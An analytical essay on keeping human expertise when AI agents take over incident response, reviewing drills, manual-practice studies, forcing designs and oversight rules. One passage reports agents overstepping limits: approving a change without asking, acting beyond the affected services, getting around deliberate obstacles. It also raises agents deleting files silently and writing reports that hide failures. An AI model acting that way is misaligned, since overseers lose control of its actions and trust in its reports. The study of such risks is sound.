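Many people who use calculators would struggle to work out a square root by hand, but this rarely causes trouble. Calculators almost never give a wrong answer to the calculation somebody enters. If one breaks, others still work, and most calculations can wait while somebody fetches one. People still need to know which calculation to do, and a rough sense of the answer helps them notice a misplaced decimal point.

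Navigation is less clear-cut, because losing the skill can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which people who followed satellite directions learned less about their surroundings than people who used a map. A driver whose device fails can pull over and ask the way, but the 747 pilots who had trouble navigating without their flight computer could not. Jamming can also disable satellite navigation for everyone in an area at once, so a second receiver may not help.

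An agent that restarts a stuck service is fairly similar to a calculator, because the problem is familiar and anyone can see whether the restart worked. The comparison becomes less useful as agents choose their own next steps, because a calculator only does the sum its user enters.

### What a more capable agent may not solve

Even a very capable agent can fail along with the system it is supposed to repair, because it may need the same network, login service and monitoring data. In the 2017 outage where a blocked log collector made every command hang, an agent typing those commands would have had to wait too. Engineers also depend on these tools, but they can phone a colleague or walk to the machine room.

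A second copy of the agent is a poor backup, because it tends to fail on the same cases. Bi and colleagues ran Sol on the 90 faults three times. It diagnosed 7% to 8% of the cases in some runs but not others. Since it missed about 13% in an average run, it must have missed the same cases, roughly 8% to 11% of the total, in all three runs. Running it again would therefore have helped with only a minority of its failures. A backup agent built on a different model might have done better, but the study did not test this.

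An agent's improvisation can itself be a surprise. An agent that can get around unforeseen obstacles may also get around those put there on purpose. In a small example, the agent Reed described approved a change on an engineer's behalf when it should have asked. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may also delete files silently or write reports that conceal their failures. In the test with overlapping faults, Tian and colleagues found that about 35% of one agent's interventions reached beyond the services affected by the incident it was handling.

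None of the agents in that test attempted a forbidden operation, and agents with a short list of approved tools have less room to improvise. Another AI system might also catch such actions sooner than people would. But somebody still has to work out what the agent has done and undo it, possibly while the agent is switched off. That could be true even if agents rarely fail at their assigned tasks.

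People may also keep the authority to decide. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's outputs, intervene and override it. Some of the Microsoft developers insisted on approving an agent's work before it went into the product, because they were responsible for it. In a large incident, people from several organisations may have to agree on who goes without a service. Hochstein argues that agents do little to help people coordinate.

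But authority doesn't require every skill. A hospital director can decide to send ambulances elsewhere without knowing how to repair the patient-records system. The director does need to understand the options well enough to notice when an agent omits one or describes it misleadingly. Authority and accountability are therefore better reasons for people to keep their judgment and knowledge of the system than to keep practising every repair by hand.

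### When human capacity is worth its cost

An invented example shows how the frequency of failures and their overlap affect the decision. Suppose a team faces 20 surprises a year, and keeping its people in practice costs $60,000 a year. Each time the agent fails to handle a surprise, an out-of-practice team loses $40,000 more than a practiced one. The table uses Sol's failure rates, although not all the faults in that test were true surprises.

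| Arrangement | Surprises that reach people each year | Yearly value of practice |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that fails 13% of the time | 2.6 | $104,000 |
| The same agent run three times, which fails every time in 9% of cases | 1.8 | $72,000 |
| Two agents that each fail 13% of the time, independently | 0.34 | $13,500 |
| One better agent that fails 5% of the time | 1.0 | $40,000 |

Practice is worth its cost in the first two rows but not in the others. The figures in the second and third rows also depend on a person or an automatic check being able to tell which answer is right. None of the rows includes outages that disable every agent at once. If such outages left people to handle one surprise every two years, practice would be worth another $20,000 a year in each row, and the team with the better agent would just break even.

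The size of the harm can matter more than any of this. If each failure cost an unpractised team an extra $400,000 instead of $40,000, practice would save more than it costs in every row. In a hospital or an aircraft, where a failure may kill someone, even a very rare failure can justify a lot of training. This assumes that the training improves the response, which isn't guaranteed.

An organisation that has plenty of time to recover when its agent fails has cheaper options. The former soldiers who returned for an exercise needed only five days of retraining, so a company that could manage for a week without its agent might let some skills lapse and rebuild them when necessary. If it had only an hour, it could call in outside experts, but if many companies' agents failed at once, they would all be calling the same few experts. If it had only minutes, the people on duty would need to know what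 to do themselves.

If a system can be stopped safely, stopping it removes much of the time pressure. An online shop can close for the afternoon and lose some sales. A hospital can turn away new patients but has to keep treating those in its beds, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Where stopping is safe, people may not need to match the agent's skill at repairs. They still need to recognise when to stop the system, have a switch that works without the agent, and know how to start the system again.

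## Does regular practice without the agent keep people competent?

When an agent fails and people have only minutes to respond, they have no time to relearn forgotten skills, so they need to have practised beforehand. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some managers to find this laughable, and said they would have to provide a simulator instead.

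A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves. Operators need a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions, and at least a moving display to learn to spot faults from changes in the readings. But no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and engineers may not know how the plant would behave during a fault they can predict but have never seen. Bainbridge therefore recommended training in general strategies. An instructor can introduce rare, unexpected events, and trainees can practise solving problems with the information they have. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

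Some operators may want the practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested something close to a short period of hands-on control. People worked in a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while automation handled the engine readings, and they had to notice when the automation failed. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the control groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

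All the groups were poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes with the automation. Two groups then controlled the task manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures once the automation was back on.

This is good evidence that a short return to manual work makes people better monitors. The experiment lasted only an hour and a half, which is too short to show whether practice keeps people from losing a skill. The benefit may also be brief, since only 40 more minutes of automation followed. If on-call engineers respond the same way, one day a month without the agent would do little for their attention during the rest of the month. Handling a few alerts by hand at the start of each shift would probably help more.

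### Remembering a known procedure

Practice could preserve two abilities, which Frank and Kluge distinguish in *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*. "Temporal transfer" means carrying out a known procedure, such as restoring a database from a backup, after a long time without using it. "Adaptive transfer" means using existing skills to solve an unfamiliar problem, such as the 2017 outage in which a blocked log collector made every command hang.

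The evidence for refreshers is better for known procedures. Two experiments with 68 people each compared four ways to refresh the start-up procedure of a simulated plant:

- People who practised the start-up again kept the skill.
- People who had to demonstrate the start-up also kept the skill, but found the refresher more mentally demanding.
- People who rehearsed the steps in their heads remembered the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out.
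- People who took a test of their knowledge of the procedure had the same result as those who rehearsed it mentally.

Talking or thinking through a task therefore seems to be a poor substitute for doing it. This matters for software teams because many of their exercises are discussions around a table.

How often people need a refresher depends on the task. In a study of an emergency medical procedure, people passed if they finished within 40 seconds and got at least nine of ten checklist items right. Six months after training, 32% passed, and after a year 14% did. Another group, tested after two years, had taken a brief refresher several months earlier, and 60% of them passed. These were different groups of people, so the refresher may not explain the whole difference. Among soldiers trained in battlefield first aid, performance dropped after two months, and the researchers recommended a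 refresher within that time.

Annual training would not be frequent enough to maintain skills like these. But both studies covered recently learned physical procedures, and an engineer who has diagnosed faults for ten years probably forgets more slowly.

Some research on teams that had not used a skill for some time found that a little individual practice did a lot to restore the team's performance, but a little team practice did not do the same for individuals' performance. An organisation that can run only one kind of drill may do better to choose individual practice, although people would then not practise coordinating with each other.

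### Solving an unfamiliar problem

Frank and Kluge taught engineering students to run a simulated waste-water plant. Two weeks later, they gave the students a problem the training had not covered. Among the 33 students in the analysis, those with higher general mental ability did better, while a good memory made no detectable difference. Some of what people need to handle a surprise may therefore be hard to improve with drills. But the analysis excluded students who had received a refresher, so we can't tell from it whether refreshers help with new problems. Frank and Kluge also argue that operators can adapt a skill only if they understand why the system behaves as it does.

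How people practise can make a large difference. In a simulator experiment, 20 airline pilots flew an unfamiliar light aircraft with two propellers. Each pilot spent about 30 minutes of flying time on 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure. Half the pilots knew which fault was coming and repeated the same kind of run several times before moving on. For the other half, the researchers mixed the faults, varied details such as the wind and timing, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

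Later in the same session, all the pilots faced a new combination of faults. One engine began to lose power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control of the aircraft.

This is some of the most encouraging evidence for drills, because the pilots had not practised the problem they were tested on. That problem was still closely related to the ones they had practised, since it depended on the same principles of handling uneven thrust. The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group took 136, which was not a significant difference. With so few pilots, the experiment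 could have missed a real benefit, but it does not show that varied practice helps with unrelated problems. It also did not test whether the varied group's advantage on the thrust problem lasted beyond that day.

During practice, the pilots in the varied group took longer to identify the faults. A manager who judged the drills by speed would therefore have chosen the worse training.

### What airlines ask of their pilots

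US airlines must train pilots in certain manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. They have more discretion over practice on ordinary flights. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is still current but not binding. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. Under this guidance, the captain should decide case by case, based on factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience.

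The FAA advises airlines not to set quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. This is reasonable, but it leaves airlines without a figure for how much practice is enough. The FAA also recommends unexpected scenarios in training, because pilots know many standard exercises so well that those exercises may not measure their underlying skill.

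The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), also not binding, notes that the FAA's guidance allows for extensive manual flying in normal operations. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise on commercial flights. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

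How far airlines follow such advice is unclear. In January 2013, the FAA asked them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had done so and had no way to measure how often pilots flew manually. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, only 36% of respondents said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. Some restrictions are sensible, so the other 64% did not necessarily work for airlines that discouraged practice. Both findings also predate the current guidance.

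A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, found that many pilots relied too much on automation and lacked basic hand-flying skills. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that the group considered training and guidance insufficient. This suggests that encouraging pilots to practice hand-flying has not solved the problem, though their skills might have been worse without it.

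The FAA says it drew its recommendations from studies of accidents and incidents. Such studies can show that weak manual flying contributed to accidents, but not that a policy of more practice would prevent them. Ebbatson's finding that pilots with more recent practice held a steadier speed is more direct support, but only a correlation. For a better test, researchers could give pilots from European airlines with opposite policies the same unfamiliar problem in a simulator, and test them again after one of the airlines changed its policy.

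EASA also recommends that airlines monitor flight data to see whether manual flying makes flights less precise, which would help them balance its benefits against its risks.

### Drills for software teams

InfoQ recommends several kinds of exercise for engineers who respond to incidents, but without trial results to support them. In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do in an imagined outage, and on a game day they respond to a staged one. Chaos engineering means deliberately introducing faults into a system to see whether it keeps working. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

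These exercises don't all give people the same practice. A tabletop exercise is similar to the mental rehearsal in the plant experiments. It may help engineers remember whom to call and which steps come first, but they don't have to find the relevant line in a log. Chaos engineering mainly tests the software. If the system copes, the engineers have nothing to do, and if an agent is on duty, it does most of the work they would have practiced. A drill preserves engineers' skill at diagnosis only if they do the diagnosis themselves.

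A day without the agent is closest to Bainbridge's proposal. Engineers work on real alerts in the current system, so they also update their knowledge of what is normal. But they cannot choose what they practise. A team with 200 disturbances a month would see about seven on an average day, and perhaps none of the kind it most needs to practise. Staged faults can provide practice with the kinds that do not occur that day.

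Mitchell and colleagues want organisations using agents to adopt processes that preserve people's skill in the underlying work and to rotate overseers to protect their attention. They base this on research into automation rather than on a trial of these measures.

The colonoscopy studies can't show whether regular AI-free work preserves doctors' skill, because neither included doctors who always used AI.

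A proper trial would randomly assign people who use the same agent either to regular practice without it or to an equal amount of other training. After a year, researchers would test both groups on an ordinary fault and an unfamiliar one, with the agent switched off.

### What a practice schedule costs

The five-person team in the earlier hypothetical example faced 200 disturbances a month, and its agent cleared 90% of them. Suppose each engineer works 1,800 hours a year and the team adopts the hypothetical schedule below.

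| Activity | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each engineer handles two minor alerts a month without the agent, at 45 minutes each | 5 × 2 × 0.75 × 12 | 90 |
| Each engineer does a 90-minute drill every month | 5 × 1.5 × 12 | 90 |
| The whole team does a three-hour exercise every quarter | 5 × 3 × 4 | 60 |
| Somebody outside the team spends six hours a month preparing and reviewing the drills | 6 × 12 | 72 |
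| Total | | 312 |

This is about 3.5% of the team's 9,000 working hours. At $100 an hour, it costs $31,200 a year, not counting the safe copy of the system that the drills require. In the previous section's invented example, an out-of-practice team loses $40,000 more than a practised one each time it handles a surprise. If the schedule removed that whole difference, it would break even at less than one surprise a year. If it removed only a quarter, it would break even at about three.

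Choosing the alerts carefully makes the schedule more useful. In the earlier example, each engineer working with the agent met one kind of disturbance only once every 12.5 months. If the team also gave each engineer one alert of that kind every three months, the average gap would fall to about 2.4 months. At two alerts a month, each engineer could practice six kinds of disturbance this way.

Twelve individual drills a year are too few to keep people practiced in dozens of procedures. They are enough to repeat only two procedures every two months, the interval recommended for the soldiers. Teams therefore need to use some drills to practice methods that apply to many faults, such as comparing explanations or finding out what has changed, as Bainbridge suggested.

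Practice hours are also easy to cut. A manager who needs a feature finished this month can postpone a drill, and nothing bad will happen for a while.

### Who bears the cost of the practice

People usually do a task more slowly or less accurately when they practise without automation, which may harm customers or patients. If an agent clears a minor alert in five minutes and an engineer takes 45, the ten alerts in the schedule stay unresolved for nearly seven more hours a month in total. The team can limit the effect by choosing alerts that customers hardly notice and letting the agent step in if the problem gets worse. The handover itself need not cause trouble. In a flight simulation with 24 non-pilots, researchers found no drop in performance after people took tasks back from automation.

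The drawback of this solution is that people who practise only under easy conditions get less preparation for hard ones. Captains who follow the FAA's advice, for example, will mostly fly by hand when the weather is good and traffic is light, so they have to practise for the worst conditions in a simulator.

Practice without the agent can do patients more harm than a short delay. Suppose doctors perform 1,000 colonoscopies and leave the AI off in 100 of them for practice. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points, as it did in the 20 trials mentioned earlier, the doctors will find no adenoma in about eight patients in whom they would have found one with AI. Suppose also that the practice completely prevents a 6-point decline in unaided detection, the size of the drop in the Polish study. The practice would then make up for those eight missed detections only if the AI was unavailable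 for about 133 of the 1,000 examinations, and few hospitals would keep a tool that failed that often.

This rough calculation leaves out any benefit of the doctors' skill when the AI is on, and that benefit could be large. Still, it is a strong argument against switching off a helpful tool on real patients just for practice. Doctors could instead search for growths in recorded examinations and compare their answers with the AI's. Recordings wouldn't let them practise moving the camera, but the detection tool doesn't do that for them anyway.

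Software drills can also cause harm, since a fault introduced into a live system can spread. Teams can reduce this risk by practicing on a separate copy of the system, or by restricting the fault to a small part of the live one and preparing a way to stop it. A copy is safer but less realistic, because it may lack the real traffic and forgotten connections that make outages confusing.

Drills can also become routine, as the standard emergencies had for the 747 pilots. Varying the faults can delay this, but a team that designs its own drills will run out of ideas. Outages at other companies are a good source of new faults, because they include failures the team would not have thought of.

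Too much secrecy about drills can make engineers distrust the agent. Bainbridge warned against making automation fail artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If engineers suspect that any strange answer from their agent might be a test, they may waste time checking good advice during a real outage. They should at least know that drills take place and be able to find out quickly whether they are in one.

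## Can work be divided so that people keep learning while agents act?

Drills take people away from their ordinary work, so managers are often tempted to postpone them. A team could also arrange ordinary work so that people learn from it while an agent does most of it. For example, the agent might withhold its diagnosis until an engineer has written one, or leave certain faults for people to fix. These designs assume that what people learn depends on how they use AI as well as how much they use it.

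### Hints instead of answers

The best-known evidence for this assumption is the school experiment mentioned earlier, in which an unrestricted AI tutor lowered later exam marks by 17% and a guided one did not. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly a thousand maths students and found that the guided tutor also raised marks during practice by 127%, compared with 48% for the unrestricted one.

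The 17% drop is less certain than it looks. The researchers gave the tutors to whole classrooms, and their main analysis covered only 44. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data with methods suited to so few classrooms and estimated that the unrestricted tutor lowered exam marks by 5.4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5. The difference between the two tutors' effects on the exam was also not statistically significant. Students took the exam minutes after practising, so we don't know what they remembered a month later.

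The guided tutor did no detectable harm, but students who used it scored no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI. An agent that guides people may therefore keep them from falling behind without teaching them more than they would have learned alone. Knowledge at Wharton adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so a team shouldn't choose a design by asking its members which one taught them most.

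*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts these students with the customer-support workers, who saw how customers reacted to each reply. A student who copies a solution skips that kind of practice. Tsipursky notes that this explanation is a hypothesis, because neither study tested it.

### Diagnosing before the agent answers

In the simplest design, an engineer writes down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. This gives the engineer practice in recalling what they know and keeps the agent's answer from influencing theirs. The engineer can also compare the written diagnosis with the actual cause later. Researchers call requirements like this cognitive forcing functions. They come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

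Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, depending on the design, first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

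| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Used one of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | Does not apply | 49% |

The forcing designs therefore removed only part of the harm from bad advice. Overall accuracy was about the same with them (57%) as without them (56%). These averages imply that people using the forcing designs were about five points less accurate when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected some good advice. If the same figures applied elsewhere, forcing people to think would improve decisions only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The best agents in the fault-diagnosis test described earlier were wrong about 13% of the time, so a team using this design with them might make slightly worse decisions today in return for whatever its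 engineers learned.

People may also dislike being made to think. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but on average liked them almost as much as the other designs (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference could be due to chance. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a manager who chose a design by its ratings could end up with the one that protects people least from the AI's mistakes. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from the forcing designs.

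People who make their own diagnosis first can still defer to an agent afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made their own diagnoses and then reviewed an agent's suggestions. They corrected some of their mistakes but also abandoned some correct diagnoses. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tests prompts meant to make people think critically about an AI's plan for a writing task. Reviewing a plan is closer to approving an agent's actions than making a diagnosis is. The study measured trust, overreliance and how critically people felt they were thinking. Neither study tested whether people became better at the task without AI.

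An on-call team could try this design without delaying repairs. Anthropic's agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, which gives the engineer time to write down a guess. If an agent can fix the fault immediately, it could do so and withhold its explanation until the engineer has examined the evidence.

### Rival explanations instead of one fix

*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes Miller's proposal for "hypothesis-driven decision support", in which AI presents evidence for and against several options and a person draws the conclusion. An agent that detected rising errors might list a recent update, a lost cache and a surge in traffic as possible causes, with the evidence for each and a check that would tell them apart. The engineer would then practise comparing explanations, as the successful responders at the 2017 workshop did.

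The main drawback is the extra time, and doctors in a hurry may need a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for teams treating severely injured children. Decisions were significantly better than without AI when the AI summarised information and made a recommendation, but not when it only summarised. However, the two versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that adding the recommendation improved decisions.

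Accuracy alone may be a poor way to compare such designs. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present, either without AI or with one of four designs, ranging from a plain recommendation to evidence that people explored without a recommendation. The study separately measured how well people could tell whether the theme was there and how readily they said yes. As the title indicates, similar performance hid a bias. An engineer who blames every fault on the latest update could likewise be right fairly often but unprepared for a fault with another cause.

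A team could compromise by showing the rival explanations first and the agent's preferred fix after a few minutes, or immediately in an emergency. Battu proposes testing whether this preserves skill by giving teams the same AI model through different interfaces. One would recommend a solution immediately, and the other would ask for a diagnosis and offer alternatives first. Researchers would later test both groups without AI on problems unlike any they had seen.

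### Cases kept for people

In addition to any scheduled practice, people could permanently keep handling some faults themselves. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that AI do the incidental parts of a task and leave developers the parts that build the skills they want to learn. An occasional slowdown in an internal reporting tool would be a good fault to leave to an engineer, who has to work out the cause, because customers won't notice if it takes all afternoon.

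These cases take staff time and leave some faults unresolved for longer. The team would also have to review which faults it keeps for people as the system changes, or people would keep handling faults they had already mastered. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who resolved their own errors did better on debugging questions, which supports the idea. But I know of no trial that compares a team with reserved cases to one that hands everything over.

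Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a formal protocol for such choices. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, and their protocol puts each role through five checks, or "gates":

1. If automation would bring a net benefit of less than 15%, a person keeps the role.
2. If the risk of losing unwritten knowledge scores 0.70 or more, a person keeps it.
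3. If the risk to the organisation's resilience scores 0.70 or more, a person keeps it.
4. If the regulatory risk scores 0.70 or more, AI does the work under human supervision.
5. If the risk to trust among customers and staff scores 0.70 or more, AI assists and a person decides.

A role that passes all five gates still gets human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. Otherwise the organisation automates it.

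The second gate matters most for expertise. Its score is 0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*, where *κ* is how fully people can write the work down, *IR* is how hard the loss would be to reverse and *CM* is how critical the work is. Suppose a team rates the diagnosis of unfamiliar faults at 0.3 for *κ*, 0.7 for *IR* and 0.8 for *CM*. The score is 0.73, so people keep the work. If a manager thinks the work is slightly easier to write down and raises *κ* to 0.4, the score falls to 0.69 and the work passes the gate.

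The protocol also assumes that this risk grows by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. One of its examples, a senior role that requires a lot of expert judgment, scores 0.56. If the role passed the other checks, the organisation could automate it now, and the score would reach 0.71 after five years. By then, the people whose knowledge the gate should protect might have left.

The protocol also includes a warning for when AI does at least 80% of a process, measured by time, unless regulation requires a human in one of the remaining steps. This exception is a mistake if the aim is to preserve skill, because that person might only be approving the AI's work.

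Rodríguez Arias and colleagues chose the protocol's weights by consensus within their lab and applied it only to simplified profiles of roles, so no evidence supports its thresholds. It also scores whole roles, while a team using agents needs to decide about individual adjustments. Its main benefit is that, before automating, managers would have to consider what knowledge would be lost and record their reasons.

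### Juniors beside experts

A junior engineer can learn by working through a fault with an expert who has seen many. The junior proposes the next step and the expert asks why. People often learned this way before agents arrived, but AI makes it harder for the expert to tell what the junior understands.

*Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors on open-source software projects. The researchers read the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One mentor had accepted an applicant with a good proposal who turned out not to know how to use basic programming tools. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-generated answer.

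Some projects responded with rules about whether AI had written the code, which mentors found nearly impossible to enforce. Others required contributors to understand their code. Mentors could check this by asking contributors to explain their choices, which is also a way of teaching. An on-call team could similarly have a junior explain the agent's fix to an expert, in person and without the agent's help.

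The expert is also there to correct what the junior learns from the agent. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a study in which medical trainees advised by a systematically biased AI repeated its errors when they later worked alone. A newcomer who had learned from Anthropic's agent to mistake a lost cache for a shortage of servers might also repeat that error alone.

This arrangement uses a lot of expert time. One mentor estimated that reviewing work took 20% to 30% longer when contributors disclosed that they had used AI, and one organisation left the programme because it could no longer cope. Xing and colleagues did not interview or test the newcomers, so their study is better evidence of the burden on experts than of how much newcomers learn.

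### What agents should report

An agent that restarts a service can record what it detected, what it changed and why. Reading this record takes far less time than doing the work and could keep engineers' knowledge of the system up to date. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that an AI state its goal and assumptions before acting and explain afterwards what it did. They also recommend that it highlight risky parts and hidden assumptions instead of giving every detail equal weight.

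Reading an agent's report is probably a weak substitute for doing the work. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, a coding agent summarised its changes, but students who used it understood their programs less well than students who had written the code themselves. Reports can also be wrong, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions.

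Reports might teach more if they included the outcome. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 221 people learned a diagnostic task with AI advice, some of them with feedback after each case. Later, without AI, people who had received feedback correctly answered 56% of the cases that involved a hidden rule, compared with 48% and 46% in the other two groups. But the right answer in all of these cases was "yes", and the feedback group did slightly worse on the other cases, so they may simply have learned to say yes more often. Feedback changed people's later decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them better at diagnosis.

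### Taking turns without the agent

Staff could also rotate between assisted and unassisted work. In the invented team of five, people might take turns working a week without the agent, with whoever is unassisted handling a fifth of the 200 monthly disturbances. The agent would otherwise have cleared 36 of those 40, so at 45 minutes each, the rotation would add 27 hours of work a month, or about 3.6% of the team's time. The kind of disturbance that each person would otherwise meet only once every 12.5 months would come up about every 4.5 months on average.

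If operators rotated through unassisted weeks, somebody on the team would always have handled faults recently. The team could also compare results from assisted and unassisted weeks, but it would have to assign similar faults to both. Like other practice on real cases, rotation delays some repairs.

The closest evidence is the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues on ten minutes of manual control, but it was too short for a team to use in deciding how often to rotate.

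### Which remedies have been tested with agents?

Mitchell and colleagues list most of these ideas, and many others, as remedies for weak oversight. They want organisations to combine several because no single one is enough. The table compares their six categories of remedies with the evidence.

| Category | Examples | Closest evidence | Tested with AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first, choosing when to see the AI's answer, answering a question before a risky approval | Less reliance on wrong advice in the meal experiment | Partly. Doctors diagnosed before seeing an agent's answer, but nobody tested their later skill |
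| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone, review of related changes together | Students who reviewed changes file by file understood more | Partly. The students chose how to review |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times, planting known errors | Experiments in which AI gave wrong advice | No trial known |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in judging AI output | Refresher studies with pilots and simulated plants | No trial known |
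| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotations, shared shifts | Ten minutes of manual control | No, only with older automation |
| Role design | Expert overseers, reviewers who gain nothing from approving | None known | No trial known |

Mitchell and colleagues present two kinds of monitoring as their own proposals. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Both would detect a problem but not fix it. The measures in the inventory are reasonable to try, but organisations that adopt them now would be the first to test them.

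### An on-call team that combines the designs

The table shows how the team of five might divide its work.

| Adjustment | Who acts | Who learns | What the agent must hand back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a duplicate alert | Agent | Nobody needs to | A weekly count by type |
| Restarting a service that runs out of memory | Agent | The engineer who looks after the service | The number of restarts, the trend in memory use and a request for a permanent repair after the third restart |
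| Moving traffic away from faulty machines | Agent at quiet times, on-call engineer at busy times | On-call engineer, who predicts the effect first | What moved, how much spare capacity is left and how to reverse the move |
| Diagnosing a recurring fault that can wait | Junior, with an expert beside them | Junior | Its own diagnosis, after the junior has written one, and later the confirmed cause |
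| Investigating an unfamiliar outage | Agent and engineers in parallel | The responders, then the whole team in the review | Rival explanations, checks that would separate them and every change it has made |
| Deciding which customers lose service first | The engineer leading the response | A deputy, who writes down a choice before hearing the leader's | All the options, including those it rejected, and who would be affected by each |

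Suppose the service that runs out of memory fails at 3 a.m. The agent restarts it without waking anyone. After the third restart, the engineer who looks after the service gets the history and has to find the flaw during working hours. This spares the engineer the interruptions but leaves them the diagnosis, which is the part of the work they learn from.

The design in the fourth row takes the most time. If the team met eight such faults a month, and a junior and an expert each spent 90 minutes on every fault, the total would be 24 hours a month, or about 3% of the team's time. A team that could use only one of these designs should probably choose this one if it has juniors, because the evidence that newcomers fail to learn is stronger than the evidence that experts forget. A team of experts might do better with rotation.

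In an emergency, the team should suspend any division of work that slows the response. The agent can show its diagnosis at once, and people can compare it with their own notes the next day. But the team needs to decide beforehand what counts as an emergency, or it will soon treat ordinary busy periods as emergencies.

### Who pays for the learning

An employer saves money as soon as an agent takes over a task but may not notice the lost expertise for years. By then, the manager who made the decision may have left. Employers also have less reason than society to train people who may leave. If every company waits for others to train engineers, all of them could eventually run short.

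Battu's model illustrates how large the gap could be. In one example with invented numbers, society values future adaptive capacity about 17 times as much as the employer does. Society would do best with AI use of about 0.47, below the critical level of 0.58. The employer would do best by using AI as much as possible, even though its people's capacity would decline towards zero. It would choose to stay below the critical level only if it valued future capacity nearly half as much as society does. The result depends on the invented numbers, but it suggests that a small amount of concern for the future may not be enough to keep an employer below the critical level.

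Some employers bear the later loss themselves. A company that loses sales whenever its service fails has a reason to keep its engineers capable, if its managers recognise the risk. The incentive is weaker where customers or patients suffer most of the harm.

Incentives can also defeat a good design. An engineer whose manager counts resolved alerts has little reason to spend 90 minutes teaching a junior. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

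### What EU law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The system must also be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

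These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation Has Been Published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. An agent that restarts an online shop's servers would probably not count as high-risk.

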